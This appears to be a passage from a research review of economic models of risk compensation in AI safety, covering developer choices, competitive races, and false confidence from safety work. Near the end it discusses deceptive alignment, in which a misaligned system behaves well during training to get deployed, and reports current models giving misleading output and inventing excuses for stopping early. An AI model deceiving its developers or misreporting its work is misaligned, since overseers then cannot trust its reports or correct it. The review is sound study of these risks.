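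The condition fails when a technique helps mainly at low levels of capability. In the earlier example with $k=1$ and $S=2$, the developer chooses $C=1$ and has a 61% chance of survival. If a new technique halves the danger of the first unit of capability but leaves the danger of further units unchanged, the developer still gains nothing by going beyond $C=1$, and the chance of survival rises to 78%. If the technique had halved the danger at every level, the developer would have moved to $C=3$ and the chance of survival would have fallen to 47%. Trammell's ideal is a technique of the first kind, which makes a system that would have arrived anyway much safer without doing the same for a more powerful one that developers were holding back out of fear.

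He thinks the price effect must nevertheless be common. Survival is already certain at $C=0$, so safety work can improve it only at higher levels of capability. Any improvement must therefore grow with capability over at least part of the range.

### Who moves first

In the model, outsiders do their safety work first, and the developer then adjusts fully to it. If the developer instead committed to a capability level first, the safety work could only help. Trammell suspects that people often have this second order in mind when they choose a career, seeing their own contribution as an addition to whatever the world does anyway. Reality lies between the two, since developers respond to other people's research, but not instantly.

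The delay can be valuable. Suppose safety work rises from 2 to 4 while the developer is still working on a system with $C=1$. If it launches that system with the new technique, the chance of survival is 78% instead of 61%. The chance falls to 47% only once the developer has had time to build a system with $C=3$. The delay helps only if the developer has a system to launch in the meantime, or if existing systems still pose a danger. In Trammell's model, a system that survives deployment is safe for ever, so a technique that arrives afterwards can't make it any safer.

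Delay also makes the response hard to observe. A safety researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a paper hasn't learned much, because a developer that has become more confident may still need years to build a more capable system.

### Crowding out

A developer can also respond to outside safety work by doing less of its own, which economists call crowding out. If a company was going to do two units of safety work and outsiders do one of them, the company may do only the other. Both $S$ and $C$ then stay the same. Nobody is safer, but the developer hasn't responded by taking a bigger risk, whereas under risk compensation it would.

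Trammell excludes crowding out by assuming that the developer does no safety work. If the developer could adjust both $S$ and $C$, outside safety work might fail both because the developer does less of its own and because it builds more capability. Crowding out could even encourage the developer to build more capability, since staff and computing power no longer needed for safety work could go into capability instead.

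Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models crowding out between a company that provides a language model and the firms that build products on it, such as a travel agency worried that its chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Each firm aims for a certain total amount of safety training and subtracts whatever the provider has already contributed. Suppose a firm wants a total of 10 units. If the provider raises its useful contribution from 4 to 7, the firm cuts its own from 6 to 3. If the provider raises its contribution to 12, the firm contributes nothing and the total rises to 12. The provider's extra work may therefore leave the total unchanged but never reduces it.

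Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that more training data can fix, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its conclusion also depends on how it represents costs and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also study a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts its technology, and find that a weak safety requirement can leave the final product less safe than no requirement would. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes their result to treating costs more simply and not explicitly modeling competition and bargaining.

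### Are developers holding back?

More-than-full compensation requires that $k$ be positive and that the developer be well below the capability level it would choose if safety were no concern. Trammell illustrates the second condition with heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol largely because its dangers deter people from using it. He thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, so many people would eventually use it that it would kill more people than alcohol does now.

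The main objection in the comments on his post concerns this second condition. One commenter calls it "meaningful restraint" and doubts that it exists in AI. Developers may be going about as fast as they can, and may continue until they succeed or cause a catastrophe. In that case, safety work simply reduces risk.

Trammell largely agrees about the present. When he wrote the post, he thought that even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear wasn't holding developers back by much. But he expects this may change if developers become able to build systems that offer something close to utopia when they work and pose large risks when they don't. (Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview came later.)

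To put his reply into numbers, let $k=1$ and suppose safety work rises from 8 to 11. If the maximum useful capability is 3, the developer has already reached it, so survival improves from 69% to 76%. If the maximum is 10, the developer raises capability from 7 to 10, and survival slips from 42% to 40%. The same safety work has opposite effects because the developer can still gain from more capability in the second case. Even if developers show little restraint today, we can therefore infer little from that about how they will respond to a technique that takes ten years to mature.

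The commenter accepts that restraint could become important, but argues that safety research would still do good in that case. If every developer is holding back, the danger comes mainly from whoever is least worried. A shared and accurate view of the risk makes it less likely that one of them will press ahead, and much technical safety work helps to create that view. Trammell replies that this would be welcome, and that concern about compensation would then be a reason to keep safety work informative in this way. The disagreement is thus partly about what safety researchers produce. His $S$ only makes a system safer at a given capability level, but a real research project may also show people how much danger remains.

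Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, because safety efforts usually seem to work when researchers measure their effects, one or both of his conditions can fail, and the response takes time.

### Different preferences or different beliefs?

Another commenter objects to describing $C+k$ as specifically the developer's utility. Many AI safety researchers also expect enormous benefits from advanced AI and would accept some risk to get them. The commenter doubts that anyone could tell safety researchers from company leaders by how they value different combinations of capability and safety. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how large the risk is.

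A society that understood the risk and shared the developer's preferences would approve of the developer's choices. With $k=1$, the society's expected utility would rise from 1 at $S=1$ to 1.89 at $S=4$, matching the developer's, even though the chance of survival falls to 47%.

If society values capability as the developer does but puts the value of life without AI at 10 instead of 1, its expected utility starts at 10 and falls to 6.7 at $S=2$ and 6.1 at $S=4$. With capability limited to 3, expected utility recovers to 8.9 at $S=8$ and passes 10 only when $S$ is above about 11. The dangerous valley therefore also appears in a model where the developer chooses the level of capability.

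Trammell thinks preferences do differ. If one person cared mainly about achieving amazing things in the next few decades and another cared about the very long-run future, he thinks he could guess fairly well which one works on capabilities and which on safety. The commenter replies that even people who care most about the long run should accept some risk from AI, because it could help with other threats to humanity's survival. Trammell concedes that differences in belief may be the more important cause of disagreement.

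Which of them is right may not affect the direction of the response. Suppose a developer always believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then sets $C=2S-k$, which lowers the chance of survival at every level of $S$, but whether extra safety work raises or lowers that chance still depends on the sign of $k$.

### Later models of a single decision-maker

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question an assumption in Trammell's earlier model, that the world is perfectly safe if nobody develops anything new. If dangerous technologies already exist, further development may produce protection against them sooner. It may also make people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In the earlier model, every move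 away from $C=0$ reduces the chance of survival. If staying at $C=0$ is also dangerous, a technique that leads a developer to start could lower total risk.

The developer in Trammell's model also makes one decision with full knowledge of the odds. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) instead describes a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by advancing it and by waiting. The firm cannot undo an advance, so moving slowly preserves the option of stopping if the technology proves too dangerous. A developer that responds to a new safety technique by advancing immediately gives up some of the value of this option, a loss that Trammell's formula leaves out.

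*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a useful comparison with Trammell's result. In one version of its model, three companies act as one developer by following a common rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff. The rule sets the share of their computing power that goes to capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. The model runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger of every later system.

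When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the common rule raises the share of computing power going to capability research from 0.06% to 0.22%. The risk of catastrophe nevertheless falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the research share rises to about 2% and the risk falls to 3.5%. The developer speeds up because safety knowledge has already removed more of the danger, so another month of waiting achieves less. But it gives back only part of the gain. (Competing companies in the same model also speed up, and also give back only part of it.)

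Gan's result probably differs from Trammell's because the developers have different choices. Gan's companies can change how fast they reach the final system, but they can't make that system more powerful or decide never to build it. A new technique therefore can't lead them to build something more powerful or to give up a perfectly safe alternative. The numbers are illustrative. Several, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

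A regulator's rule can also determine the size of the response. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares a limit on the monthly danger of catastrophe with rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power. Under the limit, a developer already at the maximum permitted danger can use better safety research to move faster until it reaches that maximum again. The regulator has authorised this full compensation. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17.2 months to make the final system acceptable. Doubling the productivity of safety research would halve that minimum to 8.6 months without lowering the permitted danger. If the rule instead fixes the division of computing power, the development dates stay the same and better safety research lowers the risk.

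## Adding competitors to the calculation

The developer in the last section wanted a more capable system for its own sake. A developer with rivals may want one only to avoid losing to them, and in trying to stay ahead it may take risks that leave every competitor, including itself, worse off. Whether a safety technique helps then depends on the kind of race.

### Two firms competing for one prize

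Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) published the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* to let people explore what happens when firms must trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, introduces it with a hypothetical in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government. The group then asks why the systems that companies deploy several years later might be as risky as before.

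In the model, each firm picks a point on a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. If it avoids a disaster, a firm that accepts more risk gets a more capable system and so has a better chance of beating its rivals. The breakthrough shifts the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer. But every firm can also get more performance at the old level of risk, and each expects its rivals to do so.

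A small game shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Two firms choose capability levels $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either system can cause a disaster. The chance that neither does is

$$P=e^{-(C_1+C_2)/S},$$

which is Trammell's survival formula with two developers instead of one. If there is no disaster, firm 1 wins a prize worth 1 with probability $C_1/(C_1+C_2)$, and the loser gets nothing. A disaster costs each firm $L$. Firm 1's expected payoff is therefore

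$$P\left(\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}+L\right)-L.$$

Extra capability lowers $P$ at a proportional rate of $1/S$. When the firms are level at $C$, it raises the term in brackets at a proportional rate of $1/[C(2+4L)]$. Each firm stops where the two rates are equal, at

$$C=\frac{S}{2+4L}.$$

With $L=1$, each firm chooses $C=S/6$, and the chance of disaster is 28% for any amount of safety work. If safety work doubles, both firms double their capability, which is full compensation. Trammell's lone developer benefited from its extra capability, but these firms gain nothing because only capability relative to the rival's matters, and each still wins half the time. If they could agree to keep capability close to zero, each could expect a payoff of about 0.5 instead of 0.07.

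### When the breakthrough does help

Modeling Cooperation describes an exception. When firms already operate at a "performance boundary", where more performance would be prohibitively expensive, further safety work reduces risk, as it does at the maximum capability in Trammell's model.

The table adds a boundary of $C=2$ to the game. It compares firms that would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth ($L=1$) with firms that would lose only the chance of the prize ($L=0$).

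| Safety work, $S$ | Capability of each firm, $L=1$ | Chance of disaster, $L=1$ | Capability of each firm, $L=0$ | Chance of disaster, $L=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 28% | 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 28% | 2 | 63% |
| 8 | 1.33 | 28% | 2 | 39% |
| 12 | 2 | 28% | 2 | 28% |
| 24 | 2 | 15% | 2 | 15% |

The careless firms reach the boundary at $S=4$, after which any further safety work makes them safer. The more careful firms don't reach it until $S=12$. Doubling safety work from 4 to 8 therefore cuts the careless firms' risk from 63% to 39% but doesn't reduce the careful firms' risk. Modeling Cooperation also concludes from its own model that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. Even so, the careless firms are not safer than the careful ones at any point in the table.

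Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement might lead researchers to new technologies that push the boundary outwards. Some compensation would then occur, though probably less than among firms far from the boundary.

A breakthrough can also help, as it did for Trammell's developer, if it makes no difference beyond the capability level that firms have already reached. In the game with $L=1$, a breakthrough that halves the danger up to that level cuts the chance of disaster from 28% to 15%.

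Modeling Cooperation says that a breakthrough known to everyone can raise the risk above its original level in the tradeoff model, but calls this an edge case. The safety improvement has to extend to every level of performance, and the rule that decides the winner has to take a particular mathematical form. The group considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

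The rule for winning strongly affects risk even without a reversal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large increase in the chance of victory. In the game above, squaring each firm's capability in the formula for winning makes the race more decisive in this way and, with $L=1$, raises the chance of disaster from 28% to 49%. That chance still doesn't depend on $S$, so safety work doesn't change it.

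### When extra capability costs money

The game so far gives firms capability for free, apart from the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make them pay for it. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between capability and safety. If it spends $X_C$ on capability and $X_S$ on safety, it gets

$$C=BX_C^{\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad O=AX_S^{\alpha}C^{-\theta},$$

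where $O$ is the odds that its system is safe, so that odds of 9 mean a 90% chance. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly safety and capability improve with computing power. When $\theta$ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Firms win with the same probabilities as in the simple game and again lose $L$ in a disaster, but they must also cover their computing bills.

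A safety breakthrough that everyone knows about raises $A$ for both firms. If $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, $\theta=B=L=1$, and each firm's system can cause a disaster independently, doubling $A$ from 10 to 20 lowers the chance of disaster from about 17% to 12%. It would have fallen to 9% if the firms had kept their spending the same, so the change in spending offsets nearly two-fifths of the potential reduction. At these values, doubling capability requires four times as much computing power, so the cost acts as a soft version of the performance boundary.

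The direction of the effect can be different when computing power itself gets cheaper. Jensen and colleagues find that if two identical firms face the same price for computing power, lowering it makes them less safe when $\theta>\alpha/\beta$, meaning that rising capability makes safety harder quickly enough to outpace the extra safety firms can buy. A technique that makes AI both safer and cheaper to build combines the two effects.

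### Help for the more careful firm

Jensen and colleagues test the intuition that anyone who wants safer AI should support the more careful developer, by letting an outsider subsidise one firm's computing power. They call a firm safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive, meaning that $A$ is low. In their main example, one firm correctly believes that $A$ is 10, its rival believes $A$ is higher, and whichever firm gets the subsidy pays half price for computing power.

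Subsidising the careful firm is safer if its rival is wildly overconfident. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising the rival often does more good, and subsidising the careful firm often reduces safety. The first result holds only if the winner's system is the only one that can cause a disaster. If every competitor's system is dangerous, the careful firm may not be the right one to subsidise, even if it is much more cautious than its rival.

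The explanation is clearest in a variant where the firms disagree about how bad a disaster would be. If the careful firm gets a subsidy, its rival reduces safety to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to add enough safety to make up for that. If the less careful firm gets the subsidy instead, its lead lets it ease off the race, and the careful firm won't sacrifice as much safety to catch it. A very large subsidy avoids the problem because the other firm can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend freely on safety.

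A safety technique offered to only one company can have a similar effect to a subsidy. It may free staff and computing power that the company then uses to race. Whoever offers the technique needs to consider how the rival will respond, as well as the recipient.

Jensen and colleagues checked that each claim held by solving the model for a large but finite set of parameter values, but they didn't prove the claims mathematically. For judging a subsidy, the weakest assumption is probably the fixed prize, since real companies earn more from a better product even when no rival is close behind. Firms in the model also can't leave the race.

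*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, but reaches a more encouraging result about careful competitors. According to a summary by UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. This result may differ from that of Jensen and colleagues because a subsidised company still wants to win, whereas the public project's main purpose is safety.

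In their model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose by reaching the goal. Giving every firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but whether this makes arrival more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

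### A leader and a laggard

States face a related choice when they compete over weapons, cyber tools or systems that analyse intelligence. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned how to control the risks. The full text is a preliminary draft, so the details may change.

Two states compete for a strategic advantage. The leader starts at knowledge level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy the most capable version of the technology its knowledge allows. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk, so a state can benefit from waiting as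 long as the other side doesn't win first.

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is $-e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between them. A disaster gives both states $-1$. Enmity is always less than 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose researchers make the most capable version safer and leave the weaker version unchanged. The table uses the draft's illustrative values, with enmity at 0.3 and a 5% chance that the weaker version causes a disaster each time a state gets to use it. The last column is the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster.

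| Danger of the most capable version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most capable version. | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both deploy the most capable version they can, immediately. | 17% |
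| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

A technique that cuts the danger from 22% to 16% more than quadruples the overall risk. The least obvious effect occurs at 19%, where the leader starts to use the weaker version even though that version hasn't changed. At 22%, the leader could let the laggard catch up because both states would then behave carefully. At 19%, it expects both to be reckless if the laggard catches up, so it tries to win before then.

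According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, work to make the riskiest technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation" when competitors are not deploying those technologies. In the same example, cutting the danger from 19% to 16% raises the overall risk, a reversal. Cutting it from 19% to 8% lowers the overall risk from 9.6% to 8.6%, but this gain is attenuated because the risk would have fallen to 8.1% if the states hadn't changed their behaviour.

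Greater hostility makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more reliable at reducing risk. If enmity is 0.6, losing is so bad that both states deploy their most capable versions even when the danger is 22%. A technique that cuts the danger to 16% then lowers the overall risk from 24% to 17%, because neither state can respond by deploying a more capable version. A partly successful technique poses more risk to states on better terms, because they may still be holding back and it can lead them to stop.

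Making the weaker version safer has a very different effect. With enmity again at 0.3 and the danger of the most capable version again at 19%, cutting the danger of the weaker version from 5% to 2% lowers the overall risk from 9.6% to 3.2%. If the states had not changed their behavior, the risk would have fallen only to 5.4%. The rest of the reduction comes from states choosing the weaker version in a situation where they would have used the most capable one. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by working on a less potent version of a technology, and that it can be better to hold back a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially.

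In the model, a laggard will gamble when enmity is high and it has a decent chance of winning with what it already knows. Catching up then lowers the overall risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. When enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits and becomes dangerous only if it catches up. Sharing knowledge with a laggard could therefore reduce the risk in one rivalry and increase it in another.

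Stafford and colleagues report that the reversal still occurs when the model includes more than two states, when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it.

The draft's choice of equilibrium is harder to defend. Where several outcomes are stable, it uses the one with the lowest risk. The example at 22% has another stable outcome, in which each state would deploy its most capable version after a tie because it expects the other to do the same. The overall risk is then 10% instead of 3.7%. From that starting point, a cut to 19% now lowers overall risk slightly, though a cut to 16% still raises it. How much restraint a technique can remove depends on how far the states trusted each other to begin with, which an assessor can't learn from the technology itself.

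### Firms that copy successful rivals

In the models so far, firms and states work out their best move in advance. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead models a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers meet in pairs and race for a large prize. A safe developer always follows safety precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one ignores them and moves at speed $s$, greater than 1, but with probability $p$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

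When the prize is much larger than any income along the way, the developers' average payoffs per round are proportional to these:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $\tfrac12$ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | $(1-p)s$ | $\tfrac12(1-p)s$ |

Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and earns more per round because it finishes sooner.

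Everyone is better off in a safe population than in an unsafe one if $\tfrac12$ is greater than $\tfrac12(1-p)s$, which means

$$p>1-\frac1s.$$

Which behaviour spreads is a separate question. In a large population where developers only occasionally experiment, the favoured strategy is the one that does better on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe play therefore wins only if $\tfrac12+0$ is greater than $(1-p)s+\tfrac12(1-p)s$, which gives

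$$p>1-\frac1{3s}.$$

Between these two thresholds, developers would all do better by being safe, but unsafe play takes over.

With $s=1.5$, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk of unsafe development from 85% to 60%. At 85%, a safe developer's two payoffs add up to 0.5 and an unsafe developer's add up to about 0.34, so the population stays safe and has no disasters. At 60%, the unsafe developer's payoffs add up to 0.9, so unsafe development spreads until everyone adopts it. Each winner then has a 60% chance of disaster, and the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

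This reversal doesn't depend on the copying rule. At a 60% risk, a developer whose rival is certain to play safe can still raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 by playing unsafe, so even rational developers would abandon safety. This is true whenever the risk is below $1-1/(2s)$, or 67% in this example. Between 67% and 78%, a safe population could last if nobody experimented, and the prediction that it collapses depends on how developers learn from each other.

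A large enough safety gain would benefit the developers. If a technique cuts the risk to 20%, everyone is unsafe and earns 0.6 on average, up from 0.5 when everyone was safe. But disasters now happen, whereas there were none when the risk was 85%. This counts as an improvement in the model because a developer that has a disaster loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed. If outsiders were harmed too, the risk would have to be below 33% for the unsafe population to be better for society.

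Han and colleagues' model also assumes that safe development carries no danger, so a technique can only make unsafe development less dangerous. Many real techniques make careful development faster or cheaper. Suppose the risk from unsafe development is 75%, and a technique reduces the speed advantage of unsafe development from 1.5 to 1.2 by helping careful developers keep up. The upper threshold falls from 78% to 72%, which is below the 75% risk, so the population switches from unsafe to safe development.

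The reversal also depends on the race being short and the prize large. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to races so long that developers care mainly about income from ordinary products, and lets customers discover and reject unsafe products. In one of its settings, the speed advantage is 1.5, safety costs a quarter of the market's income per round, and customers catch half of the unsafe products. Working through the payoffs shows that safe play wins at every level of risk, so a technique that lowers the risk leaves behaviour unchanged. Below 33% risk, developers are too cautious, because as a group they would earn more by being unsafe.

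Cimpeanu and colleagues also vary which developers compete with each other. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe play becomes much less common than when everyone competes with everyone. Arranging developers on a regular grid makes almost no difference, so the reduction comes from the unequal numbers of connections. Connections in the AI industry are also unequal, which is one reason not to apply the 78% threshold to real companies.

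### An experiment with 340 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental currency, or the players split it if they tied.

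A player who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

The researchers had planned in advance to compare 60% with 90%. Theory predicts a clear difference between these levels, which lie on either side of the 78% threshold. In the researchers' analysis of their own version of the game, starting with Unsafe was stable at 60% but not at 90%. Participants, however, chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels, with a difference of less than 0.03 standard deviations. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

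The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe about a third of a standard deviation more often than the others. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the paper's regression estimates and discussion both indicate more Unsafe play at 10%.) This is evidence of risk compensation, but not that it outweighed the reduction in risk. To cancel the cut from 60% to 10%, participants would have had to choose Unsafe six times as often, and they were already choosing it frequently at 60%. There was no measurable compensation between 90% and 60%.

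Fernández Domingos and Han put more weight on how participants responded to one another. In their simpler regressions, the odds that someone chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals. But this analysis was exploratory, and the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression they had planned beforehand.

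The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still and only tentative. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being a step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two versions of the full regression. After a round in which a participant had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In the regressions that didn't separate these situations, being ahead was also associated with more Unsafe play, but not significantly at the usual 5% level.

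The experiment also could not show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant faced one rival for the same prize. The risk never fell partway through a race, which would have been closer to the arrival of a new technique. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not model disasters that harm rivals or the public. People playing online for small sums are also very different from the leaders of an AI company. Still, the experiment tested the kind of race in which theory predicts a reversal, and the predicted change in behaviour between 90% and 60% did not appear.

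### What a reversal requires

In the examples above where a safer technique raised the risk, someone was holding back before it arrived. The two states were waiting, the population of developers was following precautions, and Trammell's lone developer was keeping its system less capable than it could have been. When competitors already use the most dangerous option available, as hostile states do at an enmity of 0.6 or firms do at the performance boundary, a safer technique reduces the risk.

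It also matters which option the technique improves. In these reversals, it made a dangerous choice less dangerous but still far from safe. Overall risk fell when the weaker technology was made safer in Stafford and colleagues' model, and when careful developers were helped to move faster in Han and colleagues' model. To tell which case applies, an assessor needs to know more than the percentage by which a technique reduces danger. She also needs to know what competitors would choose without it, and whether it makes that choice or a riskier one more attractive.

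In a race, a reversal can happen even when accidents don't harm outsiders. Han and colleagues' unsafe developers bear all the harm from their own disasters and still end up with less than they had when everyone was safe, because winning imposes a loss on the rival. That loss is an externality even if the disaster harms only the developer who caused it. In the dangerous valley, by contrast, the developer gained from deploying and other people bore the harm. Making every developer fully liable for accidents would therefore not be enough to prevent a reversal in a race.

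Some mechanisms appear in only one of the models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader deploys early because it fears what will happen when the laggard catches up. The collapse of safe play at risks between 67% and 78% depends on Han and colleagues' assumption that developers copy each other. In the tradeoff model, where firms can adjust capability by small amounts, compensation is usually partial or at most full, and a reversal requires special conditions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely. Competing companies in Gan's model also offset only part of the safety gain. The most dramatic reversals come from models with a few very different options, where a small change in danger can make everyone switch at once. Real developers can release a system to fewer customers, delay it by a month or remove one capability, and the more such intermediate choices they have, the less likely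 a small safety gain is to cause a sudden jump in risk.

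## Comparing what a technique fixes with what decision-makers think it fixes

In most of the models so far, developers know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Real company leaders and regulators have to rely on test results, what researchers tell them and how a system has behaved so far. A safety technique can make all of this evidence more reassuring than the actual reduction in danger justifies, and decision-makers then respond to the safety gain they perceive.

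### How safety work creates false confidence

Sometimes alignment work makes a system look aligned when it isn't. Guest and colleagues are particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system behaves well during training so that its developer will deploy it, and then pursues its own goals. In 2023 they called this hypothetical because existing systems did not seem capable of it.

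Cruder kinds of misleading output now seem to be common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mainly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that their output on very hard tasks was quite often extremely misleading. Some AI systems also made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and it was hard to tell whether the systems believed these excuses. This is mostly one person's experience, and it isn't evidence that any system was scheming to get itself deployed. But a developer that uses such a model to check whether a safeguard works should be wary of a reassuring answer.

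Decision-makers can also overrate a safeguard against misuse, because malicious users find unexpected ways round it. In 2016, online trolls got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post many abusive tweets before the company took it down. Decision-makers may also overlook that a technique fixes only part of a problem. Guest and colleagues imagine a language model that has become less likely to advise on using viruses for terrorism but would still advise on other pathogens. If the developer's leaders don't realise this, they may think they have dealt with the risk of biological weapons.

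To reduce such mistakes, Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, who have less incentive than the developer to find a system safe, and tests likely to expose even a system that hides its misalignment. They also want developers to keep control of a system after release, for example by letting customers use it online without giving them a copy. Microsoft could correct its mistake with Tay because it was still running the chatbot. Keeping control helps much less if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe.

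A technique can also work very well on current systems and fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues worried about this with a fix for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Such a technique may not change any company's decision about a current product. The harm comes later, because a government that sees only well-behaved chatbots has less reason to create a licensing system for their more powerful successors. Guest and colleagues ask researchers to state which hazards a technique addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable systems.

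Safety work done for show increases confidence but reduces danger little or not at all. Guest and colleagues think such work could improve a developer's reputation or help the developer avoid regulation and boycotts, and it may be cheaper than work that helps. AI companies may find it especially easy, because many alignment techniques make a product both safer and more useful, so a company can describe ordinary product development as safety work. Outsiders then find it harder to know which work to reward. One remedy is for governments to pay independent experts to assess companies' claims in public. Those experts should also praise good work, even when they have doubts about the company that did it.

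### When a mistake changes the effect of safety work

Such mistakes can do a lot of damage in Trammell's model. If the lone developer always thinks safety work is twice as effective as it is, the developer chooses a capability level of $C=2S-k$ instead of $S-k$, where $k$ is again how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe.

With $S=2$ and $k=1$, a well-informed developer chooses $C=1$ and has a 61% chance of survival. The mistaken developer chooses $C=3$, believing its chance of survival is 47% when it is actually 22%. So it knowingly accepts about 13 percentage points of the extra risk and takes on the other 25 without realising.

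The formula for survival shows why such a mistake doesn't change whether more safety work helps. If the developer thinks safety work is $b$ times as effective as it is, the true chance of survival is

$$P=e^{-(bS-k)/S}=e^{-b}\times e^{k/S}.$$

The size of the mistake affects only the first factor, and the amount of safety work affects only the second. Raising $b$ from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the chance of survival by 0.37 regardless of the amount of safety work, as long as a well-informed developer would also have built something. When safety work doubles, the mistaken developer also sees it double, so mistaken and well-informed developers respond to the same proportional improvement.

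Compensation becomes stronger when the developer overestimates the improvement. In Trammell's example, a developer treats $S$ units of safety work as $S^z$ units. A real doubling of safety work looks like a quadrupling if $z$ is 2, and like an increase of only about 40% if $z$ is one-half. The table gives the true chance of survival for $k=1$.

| Safety work, $S$ | Developer is right | Always believes there is twice as much | Believes there is $S^2$ | Believes there is $\sqrt S$ |
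|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.14 | Almost 0 | 0.83 |

At $S=2$, the developer that doubles $S$ and the developer that squares it are equally overconfident, and each has a 22% chance of survival. If more safety work then raises $S$ to 4, that chance falls to 17% for the developer that doubles and 2% for the developer that squares. The developer that underrates improvements is much safer, and beyond $S=4$ more safety work raises its chance of survival. An assessor therefore needs to know how leaders will interpret the next technique, as well as how confident they are now.

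The same arithmetic applies to a single technique. Suppose $S=2$, $k=1$ and the developer has been right so far. Because of a new technique, the developer now believes that safety work has doubled.

- If the technique does nothing, survival falls from 61% to 22%.
- If it really doubles safety work, survival falls to 47%.
- If it triples safety work, survival stays at 61%, because the technique is better than the developer thinks.

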